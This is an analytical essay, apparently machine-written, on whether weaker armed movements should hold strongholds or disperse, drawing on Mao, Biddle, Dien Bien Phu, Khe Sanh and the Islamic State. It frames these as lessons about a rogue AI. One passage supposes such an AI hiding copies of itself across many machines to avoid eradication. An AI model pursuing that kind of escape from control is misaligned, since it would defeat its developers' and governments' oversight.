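# Fortified strongholds and dispersed survival in guerrilla and insurgent wars, and what they suggest about a rogue AI

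## Holding ground or scattering: the choice facing a weaker force

In guerrilla and insurgent wars, an armed movement fights a government that has more soldiers, more money and heavier weapons. Political scientists call a civil war irregular when lightly armed rebels avoid open battle with a stronger state army, and conventional when there are front lines and both sides have heavy weapons. In either kind, the weaker side has to decide whether to hold fixed ground or to scatter and hide. Many movements have done both at different times.

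The government only has to find a stationary force once. It can then bring up artillery and aircraft, close the roads, stop food and ammunition from getting in, and attack when it chooses. If the fighters scatter, the army has nothing to surround and must search every village while also guarding its own barracks, roads and towns. Splitting into small groups makes the fighters hard to destroy, but it also limits what they can do. Ten men in a farmhouse cannot take a garrison town, run a court, or protect the farmers who feed them when the soldiers come back.

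A stronghold is a fixed place that a force fortifies and means to hold against attack. Dispersal means splitting a force into small, hidden parts so that no single attack can destroy it, and concentration means gathering scattered forces to take or hold ground. A sanctuary is an area, at home or across a border, where a movement can rest and organise largely out of its enemy's reach. Unlike a stronghold, a sanctuary may need no defending, because it is, for example, a mountain range that the enemy lacks the men to garrison or a neighbouring country that it dares not enter. A state sponsor is a government that gives a movement money, arms, troops or shelter.

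Survival is also different from power. A movement survives if it still exists as an organisation able to act, and it has power if it governs or obtains most of what it fought for. A band that has spent thirty years in the hills and governs nobody has only survived. People often blur the two by repeating that the guerrilla wins as long as he does not lose. That may be fair when the enemy is a foreign army that can tire of the war and go home, but it is much less plausible when the enemy is the country's own government, which has nowhere else to go.

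### Mao's net and Mao's rear

The Chinese Communist leader Mao Zedong wrote influentially about this choice, and he treated dispersal as a tactic for particular circumstances. In a May 1938 essay in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, written some ten months into the war with Japan, he compared the guerrilla commander to a fisherman, who must be able to spread his net wide and also draw it in tight. He listed five occasions for dispersing: to threaten an enemy on the defensive, to harass him where his forces are thin, to escape encirclement, to cope with bad terrain or short supplies, and to do political work over a wide area. Even then, he wrote, a commander should never scatter his men evenly. He should keep a fairly large part together and give each detachment a task, a time limit, a place to reassemble and a means of staying in touch.

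To destroy an enemy unit, guerrillas gather against a small part of the opposing force, strike by surprise, finish quickly and leave. Mao thought that pure defence and retreat could help a force preserve itself only for a while and were "quite useless for destroying the enemy".

The same month, he placed these tactics in a longer plan. In *On Protracted War*, a series of lectures at the Communist headquarters in Yan'an, Mao (1938) argued against Chinese who thought their country was doomed and those who expected a quick victory. Japan was stronger but short of troops and fighting on foreign soil, while China was weak but vast. He therefore expected a long war with three stages.

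During the enemy's offensive, the Chinese would fight mainly a mobile war, in which large regular units advance, withdraw and regroup over a wide area without holding a fixed line. Japan would eventually run short of men and stop to guard what it had taken, and the war would enter a stalemate. Guerrilla fighting would then become the main form, and large numbers of troops would move behind the Japanese and build bases there. Mao thought that if they did this well, Japan might keep only about a third of the territory it had occupied. He called this the most trying period of the war and also the pivotal one, since the balance of strength would shift during it. The counter-offensive would come last. Mobile war would again be the main form, attacks on fixed positions would grow in importance, and the guerrillas would return to a supporting role.

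Mao's theory does not simply progress from guerrillas to a regular army, as people who know it at second hand tend to remember. He was describing a war in which China already had a large regular army, most of it under the command of his Nationalist rivals. Movements that later borrowed the scheme usually had no such army and had to build one. The claim that guerrilla fighting wears the enemy down and something else defeats him carries over to their wars. *On Guerrilla Warfare* had already called guerrilla hostilities "but one phase" of the war in 1937.

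Mao's scheme was half right as a forecast. The long stalemate came, but the great Chinese counter-offensive largely did not. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, beaten mainly by the United States and with Soviet armies advancing into Manchuria, its troops still held much of eastern China. Mao had allowed for some of this, telling his audience that China's own strength would not be enough without foreign forces and changes inside Japan. That admission counts against reading him as proof that patience and dispersal win wars unaided.

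Guerrillas behind enemy lines have no rear, meaning no safe country behind them with food, recruits and hospitals. Mao argued that they must create one, which he called a base area, or fail. Many peasant rebellions in Chinese history had roamed from province to province without a base, and he wrote that "none of them ever succeeded". That is a little too strong, since the roving rebel Li Zicheng took Beijing in 1644 and brought down the Ming dynasty there. But Li lost the city about six weeks later, so the exception barely weakens Mao's argument.

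Mao distinguished a base area from a guerrilla zone, a district that the guerrillas control when they are present and the enemy's local government controls once they leave. To turn a zone into a base, the movement must have an armed force, defeat the enemy there, and organise the population, including setting up its own local authorities. It also needs a large territory, and Mao thought small countries such as Belgium offered little or no chance of this kind of war. Mountains suited bases best, while on the plains he expected only small or seasonal ones, some of which would have to move from place to place, with tall summer crops for cover.

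The base area is a sanctuary in which the movement governs. It resembles a stronghold, but the Communists had already suffered when their leaders treated it as one.

### Jiangxi and the Long March

In the early 1930s the Chinese Communists ruled a base area in the hills of southern Jiangxi and western Fujian, and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government sent one "encirclement campaign" after another against it. By the spring of 1933 the Red Army had defeated four of them, mostly by letting Nationalist columns march in and then massing against one that had strayed from the rest. In the fifth, which began that autumn, Chiang's troops instead advanced a short distance at a time, built roads and lines of blockhouses as they went, and cut off the base's trade in salt and other goods.

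The party leaders, who had pushed Mao aside and relied on a German adviser named Otto Braun, decided to stop the Nationalists at the edge of the base. The Red Army dug in, built its own blockhouses and fought for the ground around them. In this kind of battle, the Nationalists' artillery and numbers counted most. The Nationalists took the town of Guangchang in April 1934, and by autumn the base was a fraction of its former size.

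In October 1934 about 86,000 people broke out to the west and began the retreat known as the Long March. By December more than half had died, deserted or fallen behind, many around the crossing of the Xiang River. Fewer than 10,000 of the original column reached northern Shaanxi a year after setting out. Historians usually give these figures, but none is exact.

A party meeting at Zunyi in January 1935 settled the military argument in Mao's favour. In *Problems of Strategy in China's Revolutionary War*, Mao (1936) drew the lessons for students at the Red Army College. He also attacked the opposite temptation, to copy the Northern Expedition of 1926–27 (the Nationalist campaign to unify China) and drive straight for the big cities. This is a winner's account, and his editors call the policy he opposed "the erroneous line". His own methods might not have saved Jiangxi, because the Nationalists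 crept forward from blockhouse to blockhouse and left few stray columns to lure in and destroy. Giving up the base earlier, with the army whole, may have been the only good move left.

The march moved a large body of troops from one place to another, so it is weak evidence about dispersal. The units that stayed behind are a better test. For about three years they lived in small bands in the southern hills, pursued and mostly out of contact with the leadership. Enough of them survived that the party could gather roughly 10,000 into a new army in 1937 and 1938, but they had governed almost nothing until then.

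Both groups became contenders for power largely because of outside events. Chiang's own generals kidnapped him in December 1936 and pressed him to stop fighting the Communists, and the Japanese invasion the following summer gave him a larger enemy. The Communists used the respite to build up their forces. Maher, in *Land Power Library*, the Australian Army's book-review pages, traces their growth from a clandestine network to a sanctuary in northern China to an army of two million in 1945. Counts that leave out part-time militia come to about half that. Either way, the Communists won in 1949 with a mass army that took and held cities.

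### Biddle's spectrum

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks it is misleading to see the choice as one between two opposites, as this section has so far. In his book *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) he places armed groups on a scale between two pure types. He names one after Fabius, the Roman general who harassed Hannibal's army and avoided open battle with it, and the other after Napoleon. His definitions of the two types, which Maher quotes in full, differ in five main ways.

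| | Purely Fabian | Purely Napoleonic |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Never defends any by decisive battle | Fights decisively to seize or hold it |
| Density | No massing anywhere | Shoulder to shoulder at the point of attack |
| Concealment | Among civilians | None: uniforms, and battlefields away from cities |
| Route to victory | Coercion: hurting the enemy until he gives in | Brute force |
| Weapons | Light arms, even when heavy ones are available | The heaviest available |

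Biddle scores groups from 0 at the Fabian end to 6 at the Napoleonic end. He argues that almost all warfare of the past century, by states as well as rebels, lies nearer the middle.

His reason is that fighters who stay concealed do little damage to government troops, while those who do a lot of damage expose themselves (*Rebels versus Soldiers*, Open Magazine's review of the book). Massing in the open is close to suicidal against modern firepower. Most forces do better to spread out and use cover while still defending positions, with some fighters firing to keep the enemy's heads down while others move. This is difficult because, for example, an anti-tank crew in one village has to trust that the crew in the next will stay put and that the mortars will open fire at the right minute.

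Biddle therefore gives a political explanation of who manages it, holding that a group's institutions and war aims increasingly predict its methods better than its being a non-state group. Specialists can rely on one another where authority rests on offices and rules, but often cannot where it rests on personal loyalty to rival commanders, so simpler methods are safer there. War aims matter because the training is expensive. A leadership that expects defeat to destroy it will pay for that training, while one fighting over a share of the spoils may not.

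Biddle tested this on five campaigns, using 137 interviews with people who had fought in such wars or watched them closely. The neatest comparison is between Hezbollah in southern Lebanon in 2006 and the Jaish al-Mahdi, a militia in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. Both came from Shiite Arab communities, had Iran as a state sponsor and faced far better-equipped armies. Hezbollah defended fortified villages against Israeli armour for 34 days, while the Jaish al-Mahdi kept much closer to the Fabian end. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Guerillas, Warlords, and Militias Fight More Like State Armies, Warns Stephen Biddle* describes Hezbollah's elected council and settled chain of offices. Hezbollah also regarded its conflict with Israel as existential. The Iraqi militia's leadership was personalised and divided, and its factions turned increasingly to making money.

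Five campaigns are a small sample, so Biddle's claim calls for caution. He grants that a group facing overwhelming material odds has to fight in a more Fabian way whatever its politics. He also counts violence as warfare only if it kills more than 1,000 people in battle, with at least 100 dead on each of two sides, so his claim does not cover the smallest clandestine groups. Open Magazine adds that he does not explain why the stakes should be low for so many rebels, since people rarely take up arms casually for a secession or a faith. It suggests that governments can deliberately lower the stakes, as India does by offering its insurgents surrender terms, so that defeat need not mean death for their leaders.

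The larger limit is that Biddle explains the choices of armed groups but not the outcomes of their wars, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonstate Warfare*, a set of teaching notes on his book, makes explicit. Hezbollah may have chosen the right way to defend itself in 2006, but that is little evidence of whether groups that fight that way end up governing.

We need the histories of particular movements, and statistics on how civil wars end, to find out whether a movement that scatters to survive can gain power without concentrating again and, if it cannot, why some movements survive coming into the open and others do not. People who study rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developers and of governments, ask the same questions because such a system would probably start out much weaker than the states opposing it. It might have to choose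 between defending one data centre and hiding copies of itself on many machines. If dispersal mostly helps a force survive, a rogue AI that scattered might be very hard to eradicate and still be far from taking control.

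## Dien Bien Phu, 1953–54, and its lessons for both sides

At Dien Bien Phu, a valley in the far north-west of Vietnam, insurgents besieged a stronghold held by the state's army. France, the colonial power, began building a fortified camp there in November 1953 and could supply it only by air. The Viet Minh, the Communist-led independence movement under Ho Chi Minh, surrounded the camp, wrecked its airstrip with artillery and captured it on 7 May 1954 after eight weeks of fighting. In July France agreed to give up the northern half of the country.

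The Viet Minh won at Dien Bien Phu with a regular army, though people often remember the battle as a guerrilla victory. They had started out as guerrillas, but by 1954 they had seven regular divisions, with heavy guns, trucks and a radio and telephone network. The historian Christopher Goscha writes in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ* that no other twentieth-century war of decolonisation included a siege like it.

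### Too early in the delta

When full-scale war broke out in December 1946, Ho moved his government to the hills north of the Red River Delta, the crowded rice plain around Hanoi. For more than three years the Viet Minh survived there and, across the country, in scattered pockets, which Goscha likens to islands. The French could not root them out, and they could not push the French out of the main cities.

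That changed after the Chinese Communists won their civil war in 1949. Chinese advisers and weapons began to arrive in 1950, and that autumn Vo Nguyen Giap, the Viet Minh's commander, used his first full divisions to destroy a French force on the road along the border. The French lost about 4,800 men killed or missing, and the Viet Minh gained an open supply route to China.

Giap then attacked the delta. In January 1951 he sent about 22,000 men against 9,000 French Union troops (Frenchmen, Foreign Legionnaires, North Africans, Vietnamese and others under French command) at Vinh Yen, north-west of Hanoi. In March he attacked Mao Khe, near the coast, with about 11,000 men, and from late May he used three divisions along the Day River, south of Hanoi. He lost all three battles. The delta was flat and close to French airfields, so French aircraft caught his infantry in the open and dropped napalm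 on them. The French also had three destroyers at Mao Khe and armed river flotillas on the Day.

Nobody knows how many men Giap lost in the three battles. The Viet Minh's own figures total about 1,800 dead and missing, while Western estimates total at least 15,000 dead for Vinh Yen and the Day River alone. The Western figures look too high. At Vinh Yen they would mean that Giap lost well over half his force, counting the wounded, yet units from the same two divisions attacked Mao Khe about nine weeks later. The Viet Minh count is also hard to believe, since Giap gave up trying to take the delta by direct assault.

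Giap had Chinese weapons and a numerical advantage in 1951, but he still lost. He had massed his army before it could counter French firepower, and had done so in the delta, where the French could use that firepower best. His army survived the mistake because the beaten divisions went back to hills that the French lacked the men to hold, and Chinese supplies continued to reach them there. A movement without such a sanctuary might have lost its whole army.

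### Na San

In 1952 Giap and his Chinese advisers turned to the highlands, while guerrillas in the delta went on gathering rice and recruits. That October Giap marched into the north-west towards Laos, which was also under French rule, and took several French posts on the way.

Raoul Salan, then the French commander, decided to stop Giap at Na San, a highland village with an airstrip. By late November Salan had 12,000 troops there behind 5,000 mines and more than 1,000 tons of barbed wire, and his engineers had lengthened the runway so that transport aircraft could land almost continuously. Giap attacked on 30 November. His infantry ran into wire, mines and machine-gun fire while French aircraft bombed them, and within days he gave up.

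The French concluded from Na San that they could put a fortified camp deep in enemy country, supply it by air, and let the Viet Minh take heavy losses attacking it. They paid too little attention to why Na San had held. The French commanded most of the high ground there, Giap attacked head-on before he was ready, and he never managed to stop the flow of aircraft.

The camp at Na San had not achieved much either. Giap sent his divisions round it, and in April 1953 they reached the hills above Luang Prabang, the royal capital of Laos. Time's *Battle of Indochina* described the camp's commander, a colonel, walking disconsolately along a nearly deserted airstrip. The French flew the garrison out that August.

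Giap and his advisers learned more from their defeat. As Goscha reconstructs their thinking, they decided that overrunning such a camp would take far more artillery, carefully aimed. The guns had to destroy the airstrip first, and anti-aircraft guns had to stop planes from dropping supplies and men by parachute. They also needed trucks to bring ammunition from the Chinese border, tens of thousands of labourers to mend roads and carry loads where trucks could not go, and enough food and medicine for a long battle.

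### Why Navarre chose the valley

Henri Navarre replaced Salan in May 1953. His government wanted to negotiate its way out of the war with some dignity and expected the army to improve its bargaining position without many more troops from France. Navarre proposed to enlarge the Vietnamese army that fought alongside the French, clear the delta, and launch an offensive called Atlante against the provinces the Viet Minh governed in central Vietnam. He meant to avoid big battles in the highlands until the autumn of 1954.

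Navarre's plan did not cover what he would do if Giap marched on Laos again. In July he asked Paris whether he had to defend Laos. A government committee decided on 13 November that he did not, but its answer reached him on 4 December, two weeks after he had landed troops at Dien Bien Phu.

A Paris newspaper leaked part of Navarre's plan at the end of July, and in September the Chinese gave the Viet Minh all of it. When intelligence officers told Ho Chi Minh that Navarre was massing troops in the lowlands, Ho replied that the Viet Minh would make Navarre disperse them.

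Giap still tried the delta once more. In an operation that ended on 7 November, the French caught one of his divisions there and killed, wounded or captured more than 1,000 men. He then sent troops towards Lai Chau, the last French-held town in the far north-west. It was the capital of a federation of the Tai, a highland people, many of whom sided with France.

Navarre thought he had few ways to respond. The terrain ruled out mobile warfare, he lacked the men for a defensive line reaching to Laos, and the Laotian towns were too far from Hanoi for his aircraft to supply. Lai Chau was too close to China and difficult to reach by air. Dien Bien Phu lay on a route into Laos, in the largest valley of the region, and had an old airstrip. He also hoped that Giap would attack it, as he had attacked Na San, and expose massed troops to French artillery and aircraft.

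Several of Navarre's senior subordinates objected before the operation, among them the commander of the transport aircraft. René Cogny, who commanded in northern Vietnam, warned of another Na San under worse conditions, although he later declared that he wanted a clash at Dien Bien Phu and would make Giap "eat dirt". Navarre went ahead. In Goscha's view, he misjudged what the Viet Minh had learned, because he believed they could neither haul heavy guns and anti-aircraft guns to the valley nor feed an army there for months. He also hoped China would not increase its aid after the Korean War ended in July 1953, but it did.

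*Risky Business* (Bearden, 2015), a thesis for the US Air Force's school of strategy, offers another explanation. It borrows the idea of moral hazard from the economics of insurance, where people take more risks when they do not bear the full consequences. Airlift works like insurance for a commander, who puts men in places where he would never put them if they depended on a road, and who may not know how much the air force can deliver. This fits Navarre fairly well, since he ignored the man best placed to tell him the limits of his transport fleet. But Bearden's basic test, whether an operation would have been possible without the airlift, is weak because almost any remote garrison would fail it, including one that a commander had good reasons to establish.

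### The siege

French paratroops began landing at Dien Bien Phu on 20 November 1953, with a bulldozer to repair the airstrip, and easily drove off the few Viet Minh in the valley. By the end of the year, about 12,000 French Union troops occupied a cluster of strongpoints there.

The camp soon proved impossible to reach by land. On 9 December about 2,100 men left Lai Chau on foot for Dien Bien Phu, and only 185 had arrived by 22 December. Navarre could still have flown the garrison out. According to Goscha, he kept it there because he wanted the battle. By the end of December Giap's divisions were in the hills on every side.

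Giap planned to attack on 25 January 1954, overwhelm the camp quickly and present Ho with a victory as the great powers' foreign ministers met in Berlin. *Điện Biên Phủ, Cancellation of First Attack*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal's historical dictionary of the war, reports that the French captured a Viet Minh soldier and learned the hour of the assault. Giap postponed it for a day, and during that day decided to cancel it.

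Giap later gave three main reasons for postponing the attack. First, his army had never attacked so large a position defended by tanks, heavy artillery and aircraft, and he had in mind its failed assault on Na San. Second, his gunners had never fired together on that scale, and the commander of one artillery regiment had recently admitted that he did not know how to use his guns. Third, his infantry had never attacked in waves in daylight over a long period. Some of the guns had also not arrived, and the French had strengthened their defences while he waited for them.

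Chinese advisers, some of Giap's staff and many of his troops wanted to go ahead with the quick assault. They feared that cancelling it would demoralise the soldiers and the exhausted porters. But the party leadership had told Giap to postpone if he had any doubt of complete success, and Wei Guoqing, the chief Chinese adviser, eventually agreed with him. Giap switched to a slow siege. This was probably the most important decision of the campaign, because the plan he dropped resembled the attack that had failed at Na San.

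Because of the delay, the Viet Minh, who had struggled to find 6,000 tons of rice for a January attack, now needed at least twice as much. The army's earlier campaigns had already stripped the region's villages and caused famine. Supply officers bought rice, persuaded peasants to give it up or took it by force, and collected 25,000 tons in all. More than 260,000 people carried supplies during the campaign, many pushing bicycles loaded with rice, and at least half of the porters and road workers were women. About 600 trucks brought most of the heavy weapons from China to a depot some 80 km from the valley, where technicians took the guns apart so that porters and animals could carry them into the hills.

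French bombers attacked the roads, but work gangs repaired them each time. The bombers destroyed only 32 of the trucks, and another 43 overturned. Giap also kept French forces busy elsewhere by attacking in the Central Highlands, sending one division from Dien Bien Phu into Laos and back, and slipping others into the delta. By mid-February he had about 51,000 regular soldiers around the valley.

Meanwhile, Navarre had gone ahead with Atlante, 600 km or more to the south. Goscha thinks Navarre lost the battle because of this, since the troops he used there might have changed the outcome. In January they might have done so by occupying some of the hills, but once the Viet Minh had closed the airstrip, every extra battalion also meant more men to feed by parachute.

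The assault began on the afternoon of 13 March with an artillery barrage. Béatrice, the north-eastern strongpoint, fell that night, and Gabrielle, to the north, fell on 15 March. Most of the Tai soldiers holding Anne-Marie, to the north-west, left two days later. The three positions had protected the airstrip, and by 17 March Giap's artillery had made it largely unusable.

The Viet Minh dug their guns individually into the hillsides, under thick cover, with openings through which each crew fired directly at targets it could see. Trained artillerymen usually consider this method crude and prefer to mass guns out of sight and direct them by radio, but it suited inexperienced crews. The French gunners had expected to destroy any gun that revealed itself by firing, but they could not silence these. Charles Piroth, who commanded the camp's artillery and had promised that no enemy gun would fire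 three rounds, killed himself.

After that, everything came by parachute. Anti-aircraft fire forced pilots to drop from 2,000 metres or higher, and by mid-April bad weather made the drops even harder. According to the historian Michael Neiberg, the Viet Minh destroyed or damaged 169 of the 420 aircraft available to the French for the battle.

Giap attacked the central strongpoints on 30 March and made progress for two days. French counter-attacks then drove his men back with heavy losses on both sides, and on 6 April he halted the assault and asked for recruits. From then on the Viet Minh relied mainly on trenches, which they dug forward until they could cut off one strongpoint from the next. By 22 April they held more than 90 per cent of the airfield, and the French drop zone became so small that many supply loads missed it.

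The Viet Minh were close to exhaustion too. The French intercepted messages about whole units refusing to attack, and on 29 April Giap complained to his political officers of "rightist negative thinking", by which he meant fear, fatigue and loss of faith. The party organised three days of study sessions to restore discipline. The last assault began on 1 May, and near its end the Viet Minh also used truck-mounted rocket launchers of Soviet design. The garrison's central position surrendered on the afternoon of 7 May.

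### What it cost

About 16,000 men served in the garrison in total, including reinforcements. *North Vietnam's Best General Beat France at Dien Bien Phu, Then Failed* (2025) says 16,000 French soldiers surrendered, which seems to confuse that total with the number of prisoners. The Viet Minh counted 11,721 prisoners, 4,436 of them wounded. The Red Cross evacuated 858 of the most seriously wounded, and the Viet Minh returned 3,290 prisoners four months later. Most of the others died in captivity or were Vietnamese whose fate is unknown. French counts of the dead in the valley range from about 1,600 to 2,300, and the lower figure leaves out the last three days.

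For the Viet Minh's losses the two sides' figures differ widely, though less so at Dien Bien Phu than in the delta battles.

| Battle | Viet Minh losses, by their own count | Viet Minh losses, by French or other Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Vinh Yen, January 1951 | 815 dead or missing, 2,048 wounded | 6,000–9,000 dead, 8,000 wounded, 500–600 captured |
| Mao Khe, March 1951 | 134 dead, 14 missing, 426 wounded | 2,000–3,000 dead, wounded or captured |
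| Day River, May–June 1951 | 546 dead, 280 missing, 1,700 wounded | 9,000 dead, 1,000 captured |
| Dien Bien Phu, March–May 1954 | 4,020 dead, 792 missing, 9,118 wounded | 8,000 dead, 15,000 wounded |

French military intelligence put the Viet Minh's losses at Dien Bien Phu at about 20,000, and Goscha thinks this is closer to the truth than the official 13,930. Adding the porters whom French bombers killed along the roads, he puts the campaign's losses at about 25,000. Although Giap won the battle, even the official figures mean he lost more than a quarter of the force he had assembled in February.

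### Khe Sanh and the supply line

The French could have learned from the two camps that a garrison can hold out only while supplies reach it, and that depending on one runway gives the enemy an obvious target. Well-entrenched troops with enough ammunition held Na San against a larger force, but similar troops lost Dien Bien Phu once the airstrip had gone. The besiegers also needed a supply line, and Giap won because his porters and trucks could bring up rice and shells for longer than French aircraft could supply the camp.

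Fourteen years later the Americans tested this at Khe Sanh, a US Marine base in South Vietnam near the Laotian border. North Vietnamese troops, again under Giap's overall command, surrounded it in January 1968. Mike Peeler, who commanded a US Air Force airlift squadron, writes that the garrison's roughly 6,000 defenders faced nearly 20,000 troops and could not be supplied by road. On the first day a rocket set off the main ammunition dump and destroyed some 1,500 tons, or 98 per cent of the base's ammunition.

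Under those conditions the French might well have lost Khe Sanh. The Americans held it for 77 days until a relief force reached them. Vietnam Air Losses' *The Siege of Khe Sanh (Jan 1968)* counts 452 landings and 658 parachute drops, which delivered 12,400 tons of supplies, or about 160 tons a day. Other counts go up to 18,000 tons. The airstrip stayed at least partly usable, and when it was too dangerous for aircraft to stop there, the crews dropped their loads.

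The siege of Khe Sanh supports the lesson about supply, but the Americans had other advantages that make it hard to say how much supply alone mattered. They held the hills around the base, which was about 45 km from a large American supply base, while the nearest French base to Dien Bien Phu was at least 200 km away. They also had more than 5,000 aircraft and helicopters available and dropped over 100,000 tons of bombs on the besiegers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower at Khe Sanh* likewise describes Giap's army as refighting Dien Bien Phu against an enemy with far greater means. Air supply kept the defenders armed, and the bombing probably kept the North Vietnamese from massing and digging as they had in 1954.

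Historians also disagree about whether Giap meant to take Khe Sanh. The siege began nine days before the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on South Vietnam's cities, and he may have wanted mainly to draw American troops away from them. If so, Khe Sanh is weaker evidence that a well-supplied camp can survive a determined assault.

In July 1968 the Americans abandoned Khe Sanh, and the North Vietnamese took over the area. Salan's men had left Na San in much the same way. In both places the defenders won the battle and then gave up the ground, because holding it tied down thousands of men and did little to stop an enemy who could go around it.

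An insurgent stronghold is usually worse off than any of these camps. The French and the Americans could at least try to supply their men by air. Insurgents seldom can, so a government army can often largely cut off their supplies by closing the roads around them, whereas Giap needed artillery to cut off the French.

### Why the Viet Minh could fight such a battle

By 1954 the Viet Minh had much of what Mao thought a guerrilla movement needed before it could go on the offensive, including a regular army and a base area that it governed. They also had a sanctuary in neighboring China, where the French dared not follow them. Before 1950 they had neither this sanctuary nor a modern army, and did no more than survive.

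The political scientist J. J. Zasloff, writing for the American research institute RAND, estimated that Chinese aid made up less than 20 per cent of the Viet Minh's supplies between 1946 and 1954, and came to perhaps a ninth of what the United States gave the French. He thought the aid contributed significantly to the victory, but that it was impossible to judge whether the Viet Minh could have won without it.

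China's share of total supplies probably understates how much its aid mattered. Vietnamese peasants supplied the great majority of the rice for Dien Bien Phu, with less than 2,000 tons coming from the Chinese province of Yunnan, but they could not supply howitzers. China provided the heavy guns, some of them American models that it had captured from Chiang Kai-shek's army or in Korea. Its advisers trained the divisions, and its trucks helped to bring the ammunition. Artillery caused 86 per cent of the wounds among Viet Minh soldiers at Dien Bien Phu and about three-quarters of the French Union's losses. Without the Chinese guns, Giap would have had only infantry to send against the French wire, as at Na San.

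However, the Vietnamese communist party, not the Chinese, organised the quarter of a million porters. It could conscript labour and collect food because it already governed a large part of the countryside. Zasloff's caution therefore seems right for the war as a whole, but the Viet Minh probably could not have won the battle itself without Chinese artillery.

Guerrillas remained important alongside the regular army. In the delta they kept French battalions guarding roads and villages, and Giap's raids in Laos and the Central Highlands drew in more. This is largely why the French, who had more men in Indochina as a whole, had only 12,000 at Dien Bien Phu against 51,000 Viet Minh. The dispersed fighting allowed Giap to outnumber the French where he chose to concentrate, though it did not destroy their army.

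### From a lost garrison to a lost war

The garrison was no more than about a tenth of the French Union's manpower in Indochina. After it fell, the French still held Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and much of the south. *Indochine 1954*, on the French government's history site Chemins de mémoire, notes that Paris did not regard the loss as insurmountable. General Georges Catroux, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the loss had not upset the balance of forces that spring. He thought it became a final defeat because of its effect on a war-weary French public.

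The French public had turned against the war well before the siege of Dien Bien Phu. When the war began, 52 per cent of the French favoured keeping Indochina by force, according to UQAM's entry on French opinion. By February 1954, a month before Giap's assault, only a small minority still did. These figures probably overstate how much people cared about the war. In a 1948 poll, respondents ranked Indochina at the bottom of the country's problems, and in a 1951 national poll, one in three named the cost of meat as their greatest concern.

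Alain Ruscio (1991) argues in *L'opinion française et la guerre d'Indochine (1945-1954)* that the war, unlike the later one in Algeria, never really mobilised the public, and that neither its supporters nor its opponents won mass approval. France sent no conscripts, only professional soldiers, Legionnaires and colonial troops, which must have been part of the reason. So when the garrison fell, no large body of voters demanded that the government send another army.

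French politicians had also been looking for a way out. Joseph Laniel, the prime minister, had promised in June 1953 to seek a negotiated settlement, and support in parliament was falling. The polling institute Ifop writes in *1945-1954 : La Guerre d'Indochine* (2014) that the defeat hastened the end of the war. That seems right, because France would probably still have negotiated if the camp had held, though perhaps more slowly and for better terms.

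The timing made the defeat worse. The great powers had already agreed to discuss Indochina at a conference in Geneva, and both Ho and Navarre wanted a victory to strengthen their side's bargaining position there. The conference opened on 26 April, as the last phase of the siege began, and the talks on Indochina started on 8 May, the day after the surrender. Laniel's government fell in June. His successor, Pierre Mendès France, promised to reach an agreement within a month or resign.

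By then the United States was paying for most of the French war, and it might have rescued the garrison or encouraged France to fight on. American leaders considered air strikes during the siege, but President Eisenhower would not act without allies, and the British refused to join.

Ho did not get all he had fought for either. The ceasefire of 21 July divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel and required the Viet Minh to withdraw from areas they governed further south. The Soviet Union and China pressed them to accept, but the Viet Minh leaders also privately admitted that they could not yet defeat the French throughout Indochina, and they feared that the Americans would intervene if the war went on. The siege had pushed their soldiers and peasants close to breaking point. The leaders hoped to win the south in elections planned for 1956, but these never took place, and they took the south only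 in 1975, after another war.

By the definition used here, the Viet Minh gained power in 1954, because they governed the northern half of the country. Their army had won a battle it could not easily have repeated, against an enemy already half-inclined to leave. Without both the victory and France's weak commitment to the war, partition on those terms would have been much less likely. If Giap had lost in January, the French would have gone to Geneva in a far stronger position. Paris could also have replaced the garrison and continued the war if the French public had cared about Indochina as it later cared about Algeria.

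Algeria also limits how much we can generalise from the Viet Minh. Goscha quotes Frantz Fanon, a doctor and writer in the Algerian independence movement, who wrote in 1961 that colonised peoples were asking how to bring about another Dien Bien Phu. The Algerians never won a battle like that. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the larger Algerian units inside the country, and French border defences kept the Algerian regular troops in Tunisia and Morocco largely out of the fighting. France still granted independence in 1962, after the war had divided French politics and brought down the Fourth Republic.

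## Mosul, 2014–2017: the Islamic State gains and loses a city

The Islamic State, a Sunni jihadist movement that began in Iraq, went into hiding after 2008. It took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in 2014, lost thousands of men defending it in 2016 and 2017, and then went back into hiding. Because its strategy changed while its organisation and much of its terrain stayed the same, the effect of strategy is easier to see here than in a comparison of Mao's and Giap's armies, which fought in different countries against different enemies.

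Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian, founded the Islamic State in 2004 as al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group became the Islamic State of Iraq in 2006, added Syria to its name in 2013 and dropped both countries from it in 2014.

### The years underground

The group first proclaimed a state in October 2006, when it was strong in many Sunni Arab districts but held no city that American troops could not enter. Fishman (2010), in *Dysfunction and Decline*, counted the proclamation as one of the group's two great overreaches. The other was provoking Iraq's Shia majority into a backlash from which the group could not protect the Sunnis.

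The group also mistreated the people it lived among. McCants and Whiteside, in *The Islamic State's coming rural revival*, describe fighters who killed young tribesmen for working with the Americans, broke smokers' fingers and cut into the tribal sheikhs' illicit profits. Several sheikhs then joined the Americans. Their militias, known as the Awakening, put up checkpoints almost everywhere in the Sunni areas, according to the military affairs website War on the Rocks.

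In March 2008, exhausted by two years of fighting, the group broke up its fighting units. Its leader, Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, had complained that his men no longer had anywhere they could hold out for even fifteen minutes. The group's weekly newsletter, al-Naba, gave the details only nine years later, in an article that *Insurgents Again* (Hassan, 2017) summarises.

Scattering did not make the leaders safe. In April 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed Abu Omar and his war minister. That June the American commander in Iraq, General Ray Odierno, said the two armies had killed or captured 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about 90 days (Long War Journal, 2010). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that this followed the infiltration of the group's apparent headquarters in Mosul. Even a hidden movement needs people to handle its money and messages, and an enemy who finds them can find many other members.

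Baker's US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Harbingers of the Caliphate* (2016), puts the group at roughly 700 members at the end of 2011. *Islamic State of Iraq and al Sham (ISIS) Narrative* (2015), a profile by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, gives higher numbers but a similar decline.

| Year | Fighters, as START estimates them | What the group was doing |
|---|---|---|
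| 2005 | More than 1,000 | Insurgency under Zarqawi |
| 2007 | 5,000–10,000 | Fighting the Americans and the Awakening |
| 2008 | 2,000–4,000 | Breaking up its units |
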